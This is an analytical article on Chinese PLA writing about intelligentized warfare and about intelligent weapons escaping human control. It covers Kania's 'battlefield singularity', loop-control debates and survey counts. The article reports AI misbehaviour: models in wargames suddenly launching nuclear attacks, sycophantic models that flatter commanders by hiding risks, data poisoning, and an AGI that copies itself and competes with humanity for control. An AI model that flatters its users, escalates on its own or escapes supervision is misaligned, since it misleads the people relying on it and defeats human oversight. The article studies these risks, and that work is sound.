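# Chinese military writing on intelligent weapons escaping human control

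## The publications and the idea of intelligentized warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, has published extensively on how artificial intelligence will change war. Officers and military academics write most of this work for the PLA's newspaper and for the journals and textbooks of its research institutes. They usually write about how to win with quicker decisions, drone swarms and better intelligence, but some also warn that intelligent weapons could escape their users' control. Western readers learned of this writing largely through the American analyst Elsa Kania, who reported in 2017 on the idea of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow each decision.

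A colonel's signed warning is much weaker evidence of Chinese policy than an order from the Central Military Commission, though the two can look alike in English translation. The Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, is the Party body that commands the PLA.

### PLA Daily and its theory pages

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the Commission's official newspaper. It first appeared on 1 January 1956 and is now part of a joint military media group under the Commission's Political Work Department, which handles Party affairs, ideology and personnel across the armed forces. Its staff are serving soldiers or civilian employees of the military, and they are promoted within the military's own system. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026) found no independent board, charter or outside regulator that could override the political authorities on what the newspaper prints.

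Soldiers are the main readers of PLA Daily. Military rules call for a subscription in every squad, though the public has also been able to get the paper since 1987. A PLA Daily article about drones is therefore mainly something the PLA wants its own people to read. According to State Media Monitor, the paper's managers also describe its coverage of Taiwan, Japan and foreign militaries as guiding public opinion in support of China's political, diplomatic and military struggles. An article on the dangers of American autonomous weapons may be part of that effort, so it matters whose weapons an author means.

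The newspaper typically prints four military theory articles every Tuesday and Thursday. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, counted about 370 of them for 2023. Some appear on a page called Military Forum (军事论坛), whose column "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" (智能化战争面面观) had passed 70 instalments by April 2023. Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, filled a page of the column with an essay on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Both work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Their essay is largely a string of questions, such as "Will AGI make war disappear?", and contains no instructions.

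Editors check each article against military and Party positions, according to the essay's English translator. Writers still have considerable room to disagree within those limits. In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) found that authors in the Chinese official press contradicted one another even on whether machines will eventually replace human commanders. They cautioned that the ideas in these articles may not represent official policy.

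### The Academy and the University

Two of the institutions that employ these writers matter most. The Academy of Military Science, founded in 1958, takes its tasks from the Central Military Commission and reports to it. Joel Wuthnow, in *China's "New" Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, 2019), describes its fundamental purpose as writing the PLA's internal guidance on how to use military force, from tactics to strategy, which Western armies call doctrine. The Academy also drafts China's defence white papers and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. In 2017 it absorbed six institutes, most of them technical, because Xi wanted the people who write doctrine to work with engineers. Two years later, Wuthnow's Chinese contacts told him that the two groups still largely kept to themselves.

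The National Defense University, which also answers to the Commission, trains commanders from the rank of senior colonel upwards, and its professors write their textbooks. University authors therefore teach the officers who will command under rules drafted by Academy authors' colleagues. A newspaper article by an author from either institution does not commit that institution to its views. Academy authors wrote more than a quarter of the 52 press articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan examined, so an author's employer can be a better guide to an article's weight than the name of the newspaper.

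### What each kind of text can prove

The PLA has no single word for "doctrine". *The PLA’s New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) lists several Chinese terms that together cover its meaning, among them "operations regulations" (作战条令) and "operational methods" (作战方法). Unlike an essay, doctrine of any of these kinds is binding on officers. The table orders the texts from least to most binding.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
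|---|---|---|---|
| Signed article in PLA Daily | One or a few authors, after a political check | Officers may raise the idea in front of the troops | Whether any commander agrees |
| Article in *China Military Science* | Individual scholars, in the Academy's journal | The idea has come close to the people who draft doctrine | Whether they took it up |
| Defence white paper | The State Council Information Office | What the government wants foreigners to understand | What the PLA tells its own officers |
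| Strategy textbook | The Academy or the University | What senior officers learn | What orders they are under |
| Party congress report | The Party leadership | The direction for later plans | How units should carry it out |
| Guidelines and operations regulations | The Central Military Commission | How the PLA must fight | The detail, which stays out of public view |

The white paper carries the government's name but ranks below the textbook in the middle rows because it is meant to explain China's defence to the international community. The State Council Information Office states this aim in the preface to *China's National Defense in the New Era* (2019). Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Wood (2015), in *Special Issue on 2015 Defense White Paper on Military Strategy*, ranked the previous edition below the *Science of Military Strategy*, the PLA's main strategy textbook, for the same reason. The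 textbook is teaching material, not doctrine, but its writers probably had access to secret strategy documents, as Wuthnow (2021) points out in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*.

Some articles pass on an official line, even among the least binding texts at the top of the table. After the 2022 Party congress, the navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, ran a series explaining Xi's words on unmanned forces to naval personnel. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su 2024) was one instalment. Such writing can usually be recognized by its repetition. When the Commission issued new guidelines on joint operations in November 2020, Finkelstein gathered 37 articles about them and found that most of the announcements used nearly the same official wording. Essays on intelligent weapons differ far more, in argument and even in vocabulary, which suggests that senior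 authorities have not yet settled the matter.

The 2020 guidelines, by contrast, have a "binding effect on lower-level operations regulations", an officer of the Commission's Joint Staff Department told state television. The PLA has not published them, and in recent years it has not published its formal military strategy either. Outsiders looking for AI warnings in Chinese doctrine therefore have to search newspapers, textbooks and press conferences for traces of these unpublished documents. If they find no sign of a warning in the guidelines or the strategy, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

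Since 1 March 2026, the PLA has had formal rules for how an idea moves from an essay to a regulation, called the Regulations on Military Theory Work. The full text is not public, so Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced together its content from official statements and a Military Forum series. Units report problems that existing theory does not cover up the chain of command. Research teams then win projects in open competition or receive them directly, and panels of experts, fellow researchers and likely users judge the results. One fault the PLA hopes to correct is "self-directed agendas", so by its own account some of its theorists have been choosing their own subjects. An essay that warns about AI may therefore reflect only its author's interests.

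### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese writers place intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) third in a historical sequence. Mechanized warfare, which dominated much of the twentieth century, replaced human strength with machines and depended on the mobility, range and destructive power of tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatized warfare, from the 1990s, joined those machines through networks and gave the advantage to the side that could gather information and deny it to the enemy. In intelligentized warfare, AI takes over part of what people used to do with the information. In an artillery strike, for example, a mechanized army needs a powerful gun, while an informatized army sends the gun coordinates from a distant drone. In an intelligentized army, software spots the target in the drone's video, picks which gun should fire and may give the order.

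Chinese military writers disagree about how to define intelligentized warfare. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) collects the competing definitions. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University describe a form of war that rests primarily on AI technologies and methods, and they expect it to change war as much as gunpowder or the steam engine did. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call it the highest form of informatized war, and therefore a continuation of it. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering says that whether it is a break or a continuation depends on how AI develops. As late as 2021, *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon) reported that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan.

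The dispute bears on human control. Iida traces it to different expectations of AI. Writers who expect AI to remain an aid to human intelligence see continuity, with human commanders still in charge. Those who expect it soon to match or surpass human intelligence see a new kind of war, which reopens the question of who commands.

The Chinese government's 2015 defence white paper still described war as evolving towards informatization. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the “New Era”* records that the white paper applied the word "intelligent" to weapons, in a list with "stealthy and unmanned". In October 2017 Xi told the Party congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote the phrase from Xi's report, and China Daily carried an English version of it at the time, although Takagi writes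 that the concept was missing from that congress. The term for the new form of war entered a white paper in July 2019, with the statement that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon".

Xi went further in his October 2022 *Report to the 20th National Congress of the Communist Party of China*, using "intelligentization" three times by Takagi's count. He said that the PLA would study the characteristics and laws of "informatized and intelligent warfare" (the Hudson Institute's translation) and speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Intelligentized warfare was now a current task for the PLA as well as a future prospect. The pledge to study its laws also implies that the PLA did not think it knew them yet.

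### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons, in China as elsewhere, focus on the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. With a human *in* the loop, a drone hunting for a mobile missile launcher sends back a picture of what looks like one and fires only if an operator approves. With a human *on* the loop, the drone fires by itself after, say, twenty seconds unless a supervisor who is watching calls it off. With the human *out* of the loop, a crew launches the drone towards an area and takes no further part, and the drone strikes whatever matches its description of a launcher.

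The middle case is harder to classify because the supervisor's control depends on the number of drones and the time available. A supervisor with one drone and twenty seconds can exercise judgement, but with forty drones, or only two seconds, the same person has a formal power to intervene that they can rarely use.

Rong and Hu name only the two extremes, full human oversight (in the loop) and complete autonomy (out of the loop). Iida found that Chinese writers had no fixed term for decisions shared between people and machines and used at least three. Some writers instead divide decisions between people and AI by level of command. In PLA Daily in April 2019, Yuan Yun and two co-authors from the Academy of Military Science proposed giving AI command authority over tactical actions such as air and missile defence, where human reactions are too slow. People would take back control in politically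 sensitive or unusually complex cases. In campaigns, AI could take over part of operational planning and target selection. At the strategic level, people would keep the decisions on when to begin and end fighting and on weapons that cause mass casualties. Under such a division, an author can insist on human control of war and still accept a missile battery that fires without human involvement.

### 失控, or loss of control

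The Chinese word behind most English references to AI "escaping control" is 失控 (*shikong*), an everyday word that literally means "lose control". Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry on it for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, published in December 2025 by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese writing, where people use it simply as the opposite of control.

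Li separates two meanings of 失控. In the first, something stops working according to its rules or to what people want from it. In the second, people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Either can happen without the other. A drone that wanders off course because its navigation fails is 失控 in the first sense, even if its crew can still switch it off. A swarm that works exactly as its designers planned, but too fast for anyone to intervene, is 失控 only in the second. Under Li's proposed definition, a system is 失控 if it departs from the goals that people intended or if people cannot effectively supervise it and step in.

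Other Chinese documents use 失控 ("loss of control") more broadly. Li quotes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a Chinese policy document, on a future AI that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, copies itself, acquires resources and competes with humanity for control. The framework also covers loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is that a chatbot could help a terrorist, and the AI need not disobey anyone. So when a PLA author writes that unmanned weapons may 失控, readers can tell only from the surrounding sentences whether the author means a jammed radio link or a machine takeover.

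Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as finance, train or equip it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system" in these tests. A commander who planned the drone's mission but never ordered the particular shot would then have overall control of the weapon but not effective control of what it did.

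## The battlefield singularity and Elsa Kania's reading of it

### Lessons from a board game

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game that the Chinese invented and call *weiqi*. The PLA lacks combat experience of its own and usually learns from other countries' wars, but Kania (2017) found that this match shaped its early thinking on AI and led to much of its interest in using AI for command. She published these findings in *Battlefield Singularity*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

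On 2 April, eighteen days after the last game, *China Military Science* published the summary of a workshop about the match. Leading thinkers from the Academy of Military Science, the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA engineering university, discussed what AlphaGo's victory meant for "the intelligentization of military command and decision-making". Kania cites the summary as evidence that the PLA expected a new form of war and feared falling a generation behind the American military, as it had with information technology.

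In July 2016, Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya published an article in the same journal on the new challenges intelligentization would bring for military command. In January 2017, Yuan Yi, a researcher at the Academy, asked in a headline whether AI would command future wars. According to Kania, Yuan argued that AlphaGo had shown that a machine could handle analysis and strategy as complex as those of war, and might in some respects surpass the human mind. AlphaGo then beat the world champion, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania 2017) treated the two victories together as a demonstration of AI's power. That June, a PLA Daily commentary by Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao likened the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy.

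The comparison between Go and war has limits. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody may move twice in a row. A commander has to guess where much of the enemy's force is. The match also doesn't show the value of speed, because AlphaGo won by choosing better moves and would have gained nothing by moving sooner. It therefore supports the idea that machines can plan, but the battlefield singularity also depends on a separate claim about tempo.

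The most authoritative text from this period more modestly proposed using machines to help commanders. In August 2016 the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that the PLA should use AI's "tremendous potential" in operational command, planning and decision support. PLA writers had an American model in Deep Green, a mid-2000s project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Its software was meant to generate possible courses of action, evaluate them and predict their results, so that an American commander could always decide faster than the enemy. Hu Xiaofeng, the wargaming specialist who later co-wrote the PLA Daily essay on artificial general intelligence, analysed the project at length in a July 2016 lecture.

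### How the singularity argument works

The argument starts from the OODA loop, a description of combat that the American colonel John Boyd devised and PLA writers often use. A fighter *observes* what is happening, *orients* by working out what it means, *decides* what to do and *acts*, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again. A pilot who completes the loop faster than an opponent keeps changing the fight before the opponent has finished reacting to the last change.

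AI can shorten every stage of the observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop. Software can search drone video for vehicles, compare them with known enemy units, rank possible responses and send an order to a weapon in less time than a staff officer needs to read a report. One Chinese defence industry expert, whom Kania cites, describes an "OODA 2.0" in which machines already gather and analyse information, and an AI-enabled "OODA 3.0" still to come.

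Once one side has such a system, the other has to match its speed or keep reacting to situations that have already passed. Both sides then look for delays to remove. Computers get faster, but a person still needs several seconds to look at a screen and think, so human approval takes up a growing share of each cycle. Eventually, requiring a person to approve every action becomes a handicap, so commanders move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop."

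Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 1 kilometre per second, and the ship's radar first detects it 25 kilometres away. The crew has 25 seconds, enough for an officer to check that the object is not an airliner and approve an interceptor. If ten missiles arrive together and the officer must approve each shot separately, the time for each approval falls to 25 ÷ 10 = 2.5 seconds. The actual time would be shorter, because the interceptors also need time to fly. The officer could regain the 25 seconds by approving all ten shots at once, but would then be accepting the computer's judgement that all ten objects are missiles, which is already close to being on the loop.

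The attacker in the example doesn't need AI. The missiles' speed and number create the pressure, and armed forces have faced it for a long time. Kania points out that air defence and shipborne missile defence already rely on a high degree of automation. According to the singularity argument, the same pressure will spread to the rest of combat, including decisions that staffs now discuss for hours. This follows only where human thought slows an operation down, and often it doesn't. A fleet needs days to cross an ocean however quickly somebody decides to send it, so saving a few minutes at headquarters may change very little.

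The word "singularity" comes from the technological singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence in general. Ordinary target-recognition software would be enough to bring about the battlefield version, if the software were fast and both sides trusted it.

### Kania's claim about China

For the 2017 report, Kania reviewed Chinese-language open sources: news reports, government plans, academic articles by civilians and soldiers, technical publications and patents. She also spoke with PLA academics. She called the result an initial baseline and did not present it as comprehensive. Her review can show that an idea circulated in Chinese military writing, but not how many writers held it, because she did not take a sample or count articles. She also cautioned that the PLA did not appear to have a formal AI strategy at the time and that its leaders did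 not necessarily agree with one another.

The report's best-known claim is in its executive summary, where Kania wrote that the PLA might be "less adverse" to removing people from the loop to gain an advantage. She meant less averse than the United States, whose military had been cautious, for legal and ethical reasons, about AI in decisions to use force. She had found relatively little discussion of such constraints in PLA writing.

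Her other reasons concerned how the PLA works. Its commanders tend to keep decisions at the top and distrust their subordinates. Information technology had made this worse by letting them bypass the chain of command and directly control units, or even single weapons. The PLA calls this habit "skip-echelon command" (越级指挥). Such commanders could see AI as a way to avoid relying on poorly trained or unreliable people. The PLA also likes to think of war as a science. Lieutenant General Li Qiaoming, for example, hoped that big data would make command more "scientific" and help lift the fog of war.

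Much of this was already in a June 2017 essay by Kania, The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("Digitalization"), which concluded that the PLA might come to rely more on AI than on human judgement. By November she had added reasons it might not. Leaders reluctant to delegate to colonels may be just as reluctant to delegate to software and risk losing control. The Party may also see an autonomous machine as a threat to its authority. Kania mentions that Tencent had recently shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party, one of them calling it corrupt and incompetent. She thought it unlikely that the PLA had reached a consensus on taking humans out of the loop, or that it would move to full autonomy soon. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Commission's Science and Technology Commission, expected a hybrid of human and machine to be the highest form of intelligence.

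Kania therefore treats centralized command as both a reason for the PLA to embrace AI and a reason to distrust it. That makes it weak evidence for either prediction unless one specifies the kind of AI. Software that gives a general in Beijing a clearer picture and a ready-made plan increases the general's control at the expense of staff officers, while a drone that chooses its own target takes a decision away from the general. The PLA could consistently want the software and resist the drone, in which case we could infer little about autonomous weapons from its command culture.

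### One article behind the phrase

According to Kania, "certain PLA thinkers" expected a singularity on the battlefield, but the notes supporting this claim cite only Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. This is true of the note to the executive summary, the note in The Strategy Bridge, and the three consecutive notes to the main passage on the subject, which all cite Chen's article "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". The table shows which texts support the neighbouring claims in the 2017 report.

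| Claim in the 2017 report | Text cited for it |
|---|---|
| Combat may become too fast for the human mind | Chen Hanghui, March 2016 |
| Commanders will keep final authority but leave individual decisions to machines | Chen Hanghui, March 2016 |
| Machines will become the main fighters, with people as planners and commanders | Chen Hanghui, March 2016 |
| AI will greatly speed up the decision cycle | John Boyd, 1987 |
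| The need for speed could increase reliance on AI in decisions | Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya, July 2016 |
| AlphaGo marked a turning point for AI in strategy | Yuan Yi, January 2017 |
| Hybrid human-machine intelligence is the highest form | Liu Guozhi, March 2017 |

Guo and Si come closest to a second source because they wrote about command in *China Military Science*, a journal closer to the people who draft doctrine. But Kania cites them for the growing importance of speed, not for a point at which human minds can no longer keep up. The table also lists Boyd's 1987 briefing, which explains the decision cycle but cannot show what Chinese officers expect AI to do to it.

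Chen's article appeared on China Military Online, the PLA's news website, on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. It was a quick response to the news, and Chen worked at an army command college, outside the two institutions that write the PLA's doctrine and train its most senior commanders. The article is therefore among the weakest evidence of what the PLA intends, though the idea could still be sound or popular.

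In Kania's account, Chen presents the singularity more as an opportunity than as a danger. Chen forecasts that AI and the integration of people with machines will speed up operations, that armies will want this speed in order to seize the initiative, and that military organization will change as a result. People will no longer be able to take part in each decision but will keep the ultimate authority to decide, which places them *on* the loop. Kania also reported that some in the PLA accepted that future war might overtax the human mind and force them to take people *out of* the loop. She added that PLA thinkers discussed this possibility openly, but she cited no text for this. The remark that a human in the loop can become a liability is her own. In June she had written in The Strategy Bridge that there "may be" a point at which this happens. In November she was surer of it but confined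 it to certain contexts.

Even so, a forecast like Chen's is relevant to loss of control (失控), because a supervisor with 2.5 seconds for each missile can hardly intervene. Chen's article, as Kania describes it, treats this as an organizational problem that armies will adapt to. A more worried author could describe the same facts as a loss of control.

### Later evidence

The idea also appeared outside China. The American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain published an article on "hyperwar", combat at machine speed, in July 2017, four months before Kania's report. Paul Scharre later used "singularity" in much the same sense in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. His use of the term does not independently confirm what the PLA thinks, because he worked at the same think tank as Kania, commented on her draft and wrote the preface to her report.

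In 2021 Kania still cited Chen's article, but added that she did not consider it an official or entirely authoritative view. She pointed to similar sentiments in other, reasonably authoritative writing, and her sources by then included PLA Daily articles from 2018 and 2019 on how intelligentized operations are won and how the PLA should develop military AI. She also noted that the language of humans in, on and out of the loop comes from American debates, which the PLA follows closely. She found it in a 2010 paper on drone control from the National University of Defense Technology, six years before AlphaGo played Lee. She added that some Chinese military writers were more sceptical about AI and that disagreement within the PLA probably continued. She still expected the PLA to take a different path from the American military.

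The 52 articles that Pollpeter and Kerrigan collected offer a better test, because they come from a defined search and nearly all were published after the texts Kania used for her first account. A minority of the authors expected machines to eventually replace people completely, because future war would be too fast and complex for humans. This is the strongest form of the singularity argument, and Chen was not the only one to make it. Most authors disagreed. Some drew on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war, and one PLA Daily article from June 2020 called human control "the core of intelligent operations".

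Cooperation between people and machines was among the most common themes, appearing in 34 of the 52 articles. Iida, who surveyed the PLA's debate separately, also found that its writers expected joint decision-making to become the norm, with AI and human officers making up for each other's weaknesses. The two sides of the debate agree most about small, fast engagements. Most of the authors Pollpeter and Kerrigan read wanted people to stay in command, above all at the strategic level, but would give humans only limited control over machines in tactical combat, where an officer may have seconds to stop a missile.

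## What the articles warn of, and how often

Chinese military writers describe several ways people could lose control of intelligent weapons. People may have too little time to intervene, a machine may fail because of how it was built, an enemy may tamper with it, or a crisis may move too fast for political leaders to manage. Occasionally, the writers also warn of an AI too capable for anyone to supervise. A remedy for one of these dangers may do nothing about another. Thorough testing can catch a faulty target-recognition program before it reaches a unit, but it won't slow down a crisis in which every machine works as designed.

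### Faulty design and skewed data

The simplest warnings are about weapons that do something nobody wanted because of a mistake in how they were made. A 2023 PLA Daily article that Takagi read says designers and manufacturers should prevent flaws that could send unmanned weapons out of control, and warns against cutting a weapon off completely from its human users. Other articles warn about biased training data. *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) mentions a warning that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets. In a hypothetical case, nearly all the training pictures of enemy headquarters might show large tents, because tents are easy to photograph from the air. The software might then aim missiles at a field kitchen in a tent and ignore the real headquarters in a basement.

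Testing is an incomplete remedy because a system can pass a test that resembles its training data and still fail in the field. PLA Daily writers call this the "high score, low ability" trap. Good data is also scarce in war. Some of the writers Takagi cites point out that reconnaissance and intercepted messages yield plenty of unlabelled data, and that enemy camouflage mixes false information with true. Methods that work for speech recognition or self-driving cars may therefore fail in combat.

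In July 2025 Yuan Yi, Ma Ye and Yue Shiguang warned in PLA Daily that large-scale use of humanoid robots "could lead to indiscriminate killings and accidental deaths", according to Dang's *China's military mouthpiece warns of 'moral pitfalls' of humanoid fighters*. They added that armed humanoids "clearly violate" the first of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, a rule from science fiction that a robot may not injure a human being. Any weapon breaks that rule, so it doesn't distinguish a robot that soldiers can control from one that they can't. More usefully, they called for ethical and legal research, and for robots that can "suspend and limit excessive use of force in a timely manner", as quoted in *China Warns of Rogue Robot Troops Unleashing Terminator-Style "Indiscriminate Killings"* (2025).

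Some earlier articles in Pollpeter and Kerrigan's survey discuss the reasons and the law in more detail. Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang wrote in 2018 that a machine may be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. The same year, Chen Cong proposed rules for assigning responsibility for the results. If people take no part in the decision, as may happen in air defence, the developer would be liable. If people and machines decide together, people would be responsible for human errors. If the AI only supplies data and predictions, the commander would be responsible for everything. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu objected in 2020 that spreading responsibility over so many people may leave none of them feeling guilty.

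In June 2026, PLA Daily warned about AI models that flatter commanders. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that the article traced the problem to training methods and human feedback. Developers often train a model partly on people's ratings of its answers, and if people give higher marks to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. A commander who favours landing on one beach might then get an assessment that plays down the minefield there and leaves out the other beaches. The article called such flattery a "severe threat" now that the military is bringing generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and wargaming.

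PLA authors often propose leaving the final decision to a person, but flattery weakens this remedy. An author in PLA Daily on 31 December 2024 preferred an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes". According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, the author wanted commanders to make final decisions to guard against errors arising from AI's "black-box nature". A commander who relies on a flattering model still makes the final decision, but the model's errors have already shaped it. The same author believed that human operators typically make the final decision even in autonomous missile defence, whereas Yuan Yun and colleagues had proposed giving AI that authority in the same newspaper in 2019.

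### Enemy interference

On 7 May, the Military Forum page of PLA Daily (2020) carried a short list of the risks of using AI in war. Its author points out that hacking and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war, so reliability depends on more than good design. Algorithms that learn from big data are still vulnerable to poisoned data. The author also expects more accidents when several sides deploy AI on the same battlefield, because their systems make an already confusing environment more complex.

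Luo Fengqi made a similar argument in PLA Daily that year, calling systems based on big data "extremely vulnerable to attacks" because people cannot easily interpret or trust their results. An enemy can also cut the electricity, jam the network or destroy the command centre.

Dong Jianmin's 2019 article describes a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of 6 of the 13 drones. For the attackers, this was literally loss of control (失控), but Dong presents it as a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", something an army could do to its enemy. A survey that counts articles on vulnerable AI will therefore include ambitions to exploit an enemy's systems as well as fears about one's own.

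In a 2019 PLA Daily series on military data, researchers at the Academy of Military Science proposed that the PLA check whether its data is authentic, put it into common formats and gather it in central databases. This would make errors easier to find, though a central database would also give an enemy one very valuable target. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, lists unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data as obstacles to using AI in command. An officer who complains about these obstacles may want AI sooner, so such a complaint isn't necessarily a call for caution.

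### Crises that outrun political leaders

The May 2020 article also describes a hypothetical, fully automated battlefield. As soon as war breaks out, AI systems find targets ranging from missile silos to aircraft carriers and plan fast, precise strikes. The other side has less time to respond, so it is more tempted to strike first. The article warns that the result would be devastating if an AI also made strategic decisions and misjudged the situation.

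The author calls the arms race behind this a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would be safer if they waited until the technology was reliable, but no great power dares to fall behind. One country's restraint can't solve such a problem. Yet Yuan Yi had proposed in PLA Daily in October 2019 that a major power go first by pledging not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. Yuan didn't name a country. Other authors in the CNA survey also wanted international standards but tended not to specify the rules or how to enforce them. If this is the Yuan Yi who co-wrote the article on humanoid robots, one person helped write two of the clearest warnings, six years apart.

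Pollpeter and Kerrigan reported finding no discussion of how first strikes could escalate a war. The May 2020 list is a counterexample. It appeared during the period they covered, in the newspaper that supplied 69 per cent of their articles. They may have missed it because they searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization", while the list's author writes of AI's "application in war". Their sample did include enthusiasm for striking first. In December 2019 Chong Zhiqiang called the ability to do so the "eternal winning mechanism" and expected intelligentized warfare to strengthen it. By 2023, Takagi found PLA Daily authors warning of unintended first strikes and of operations moving too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis.

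Some of the newest writing on escalation is about American AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarizes a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) noted a rise in PLA commentary on America's wartime use of AI. These writers may sincerely fear American AI and still conclude that China needs faster systems of its own. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, found that Chinese experts worry about escalation and nuclear misuse while China pursues capabilities similar to America's.

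### An AI too capable to supervise

In the 2023 articles that Takagi read, some authors offer a reassurance that covers only the period before the technological singularity. Until then, they argue, AI can approach human intelligence but not surpass it, so people will rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

Warnings about humanity's fate can concern how much freedom people give machines, even machines that aren't superhuman. An author in the Party journal *Qiushi* wrote in October 2019 that total autonomy for machines would be "a disaster for the whole human race", and recommended that commanders at all levels personally decide when to begin operations and issue the orders.

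Rong and Hu of the National Defense University, who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in January 2025, consider a machine cleverer than its users. They ask, "Facing powerful AGI in the future, can we truly control it?" They cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent, and research teams that doubt whether people could supervise a superintelligent AI. They also mention wargames in which language models "suddenly launched nuclear attacks", even from a neutral posture.

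In their essay, Rong and Hu argue that AGI will frighten an enemy much less if people keep the authority to fire, presumably because the enemy fears its speed. But if people give up that authority, they leave human life and death to machines that have no relation to them. An army that wants the full deterrent effect therefore has to accept the loss of control that Rong and Hu fear.

Rong and Hu insist that AI must remain under human control and that people must "align" it with human values, but they don't explain how this could work if Hinton is right. They tell readers to "boldly embrace" AGI while remaining cautious. The immediate tasks they name are learning to cooperate with it and guarding against a surprise attack by an adversary's AGI. Ye Chaoyang adds in the editor's afterword that nobody can halt the technology. Readers who accept this have little reason to consider doing without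 AGI, even if they think people couldn't control it.

The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* found no later writing that followed up on the essay's discussion of these dangers. PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as procurement, the use of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and the integration of AI into command and surveillance networks. The translator doesn't describe a systematic search, so smaller follow-ups may exist.

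### What the surveys counted

Three surveys give some idea of how common the warnings are, although none of them counts articles about loss of control.

| Survey | Texts | Method | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from six Chinese outlets, October 2017 to December 2020 | Search for two terms, then coding by theme | 11 articles raise ethical issues |
| Takagi | About 370 military theory articles in PLA Daily, all from 2023 | Review of the whole year's output | 132 articles discuss military AI, and some warn of weapons going out of control |
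| Lim | More than 145,000 PLA Daily articles, January 2018 to June 2026 | Keyword search of the full text | From 2018 to 2025, articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 a year, and those affirming the commander's final authority from 45 to 153 |

The 11 articles in the CNA survey make up about a fifth of the sample. They also cover matters such as soldiers becoming numb to killing, so the share that deals with control may be smaller. But the count excludes warnings about corrupted data or inflexible machines. Takagi's survey doesn't depend on a choice of search terms, but it covers a single year. Takagi gives exact figures for uses of AI (40 articles on military decision-making and 27 on unmanned weapons), but only words like "some" and "many" for the dangers.

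Lim's survey, by far the largest, counted articles that explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, in phrases such as "the commander decides". This doesn't measure how many articles warn of losing control, because an author may affirm the commander's authority without seeing any danger in AI, or warn that drone swarms could escape control without mentioning that authority.

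The share of articles mentioning AI that contained the assurances rose from 4.7 per cent in 2018 (45 of 967) to 6.1 per cent in 2025 (153 of 2,513). Much of the increase probably comes from a change of subject, because the number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period. The usual reason given for the assurance is that only a human commander can bear responsibility for war. That reason would apply even to an AI that never made a mistake, so the increase doesn't show that fear of AI is rising.

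Lim acknowledges that keyword counts can't show what officers believe, and treats them as evidence of the position that the PLA has repeatedly authorized in print. The counts also don't account for context, so a report on an American general's promise to keep a human in the loop might count the same as a Chinese officer's argument for doing so.

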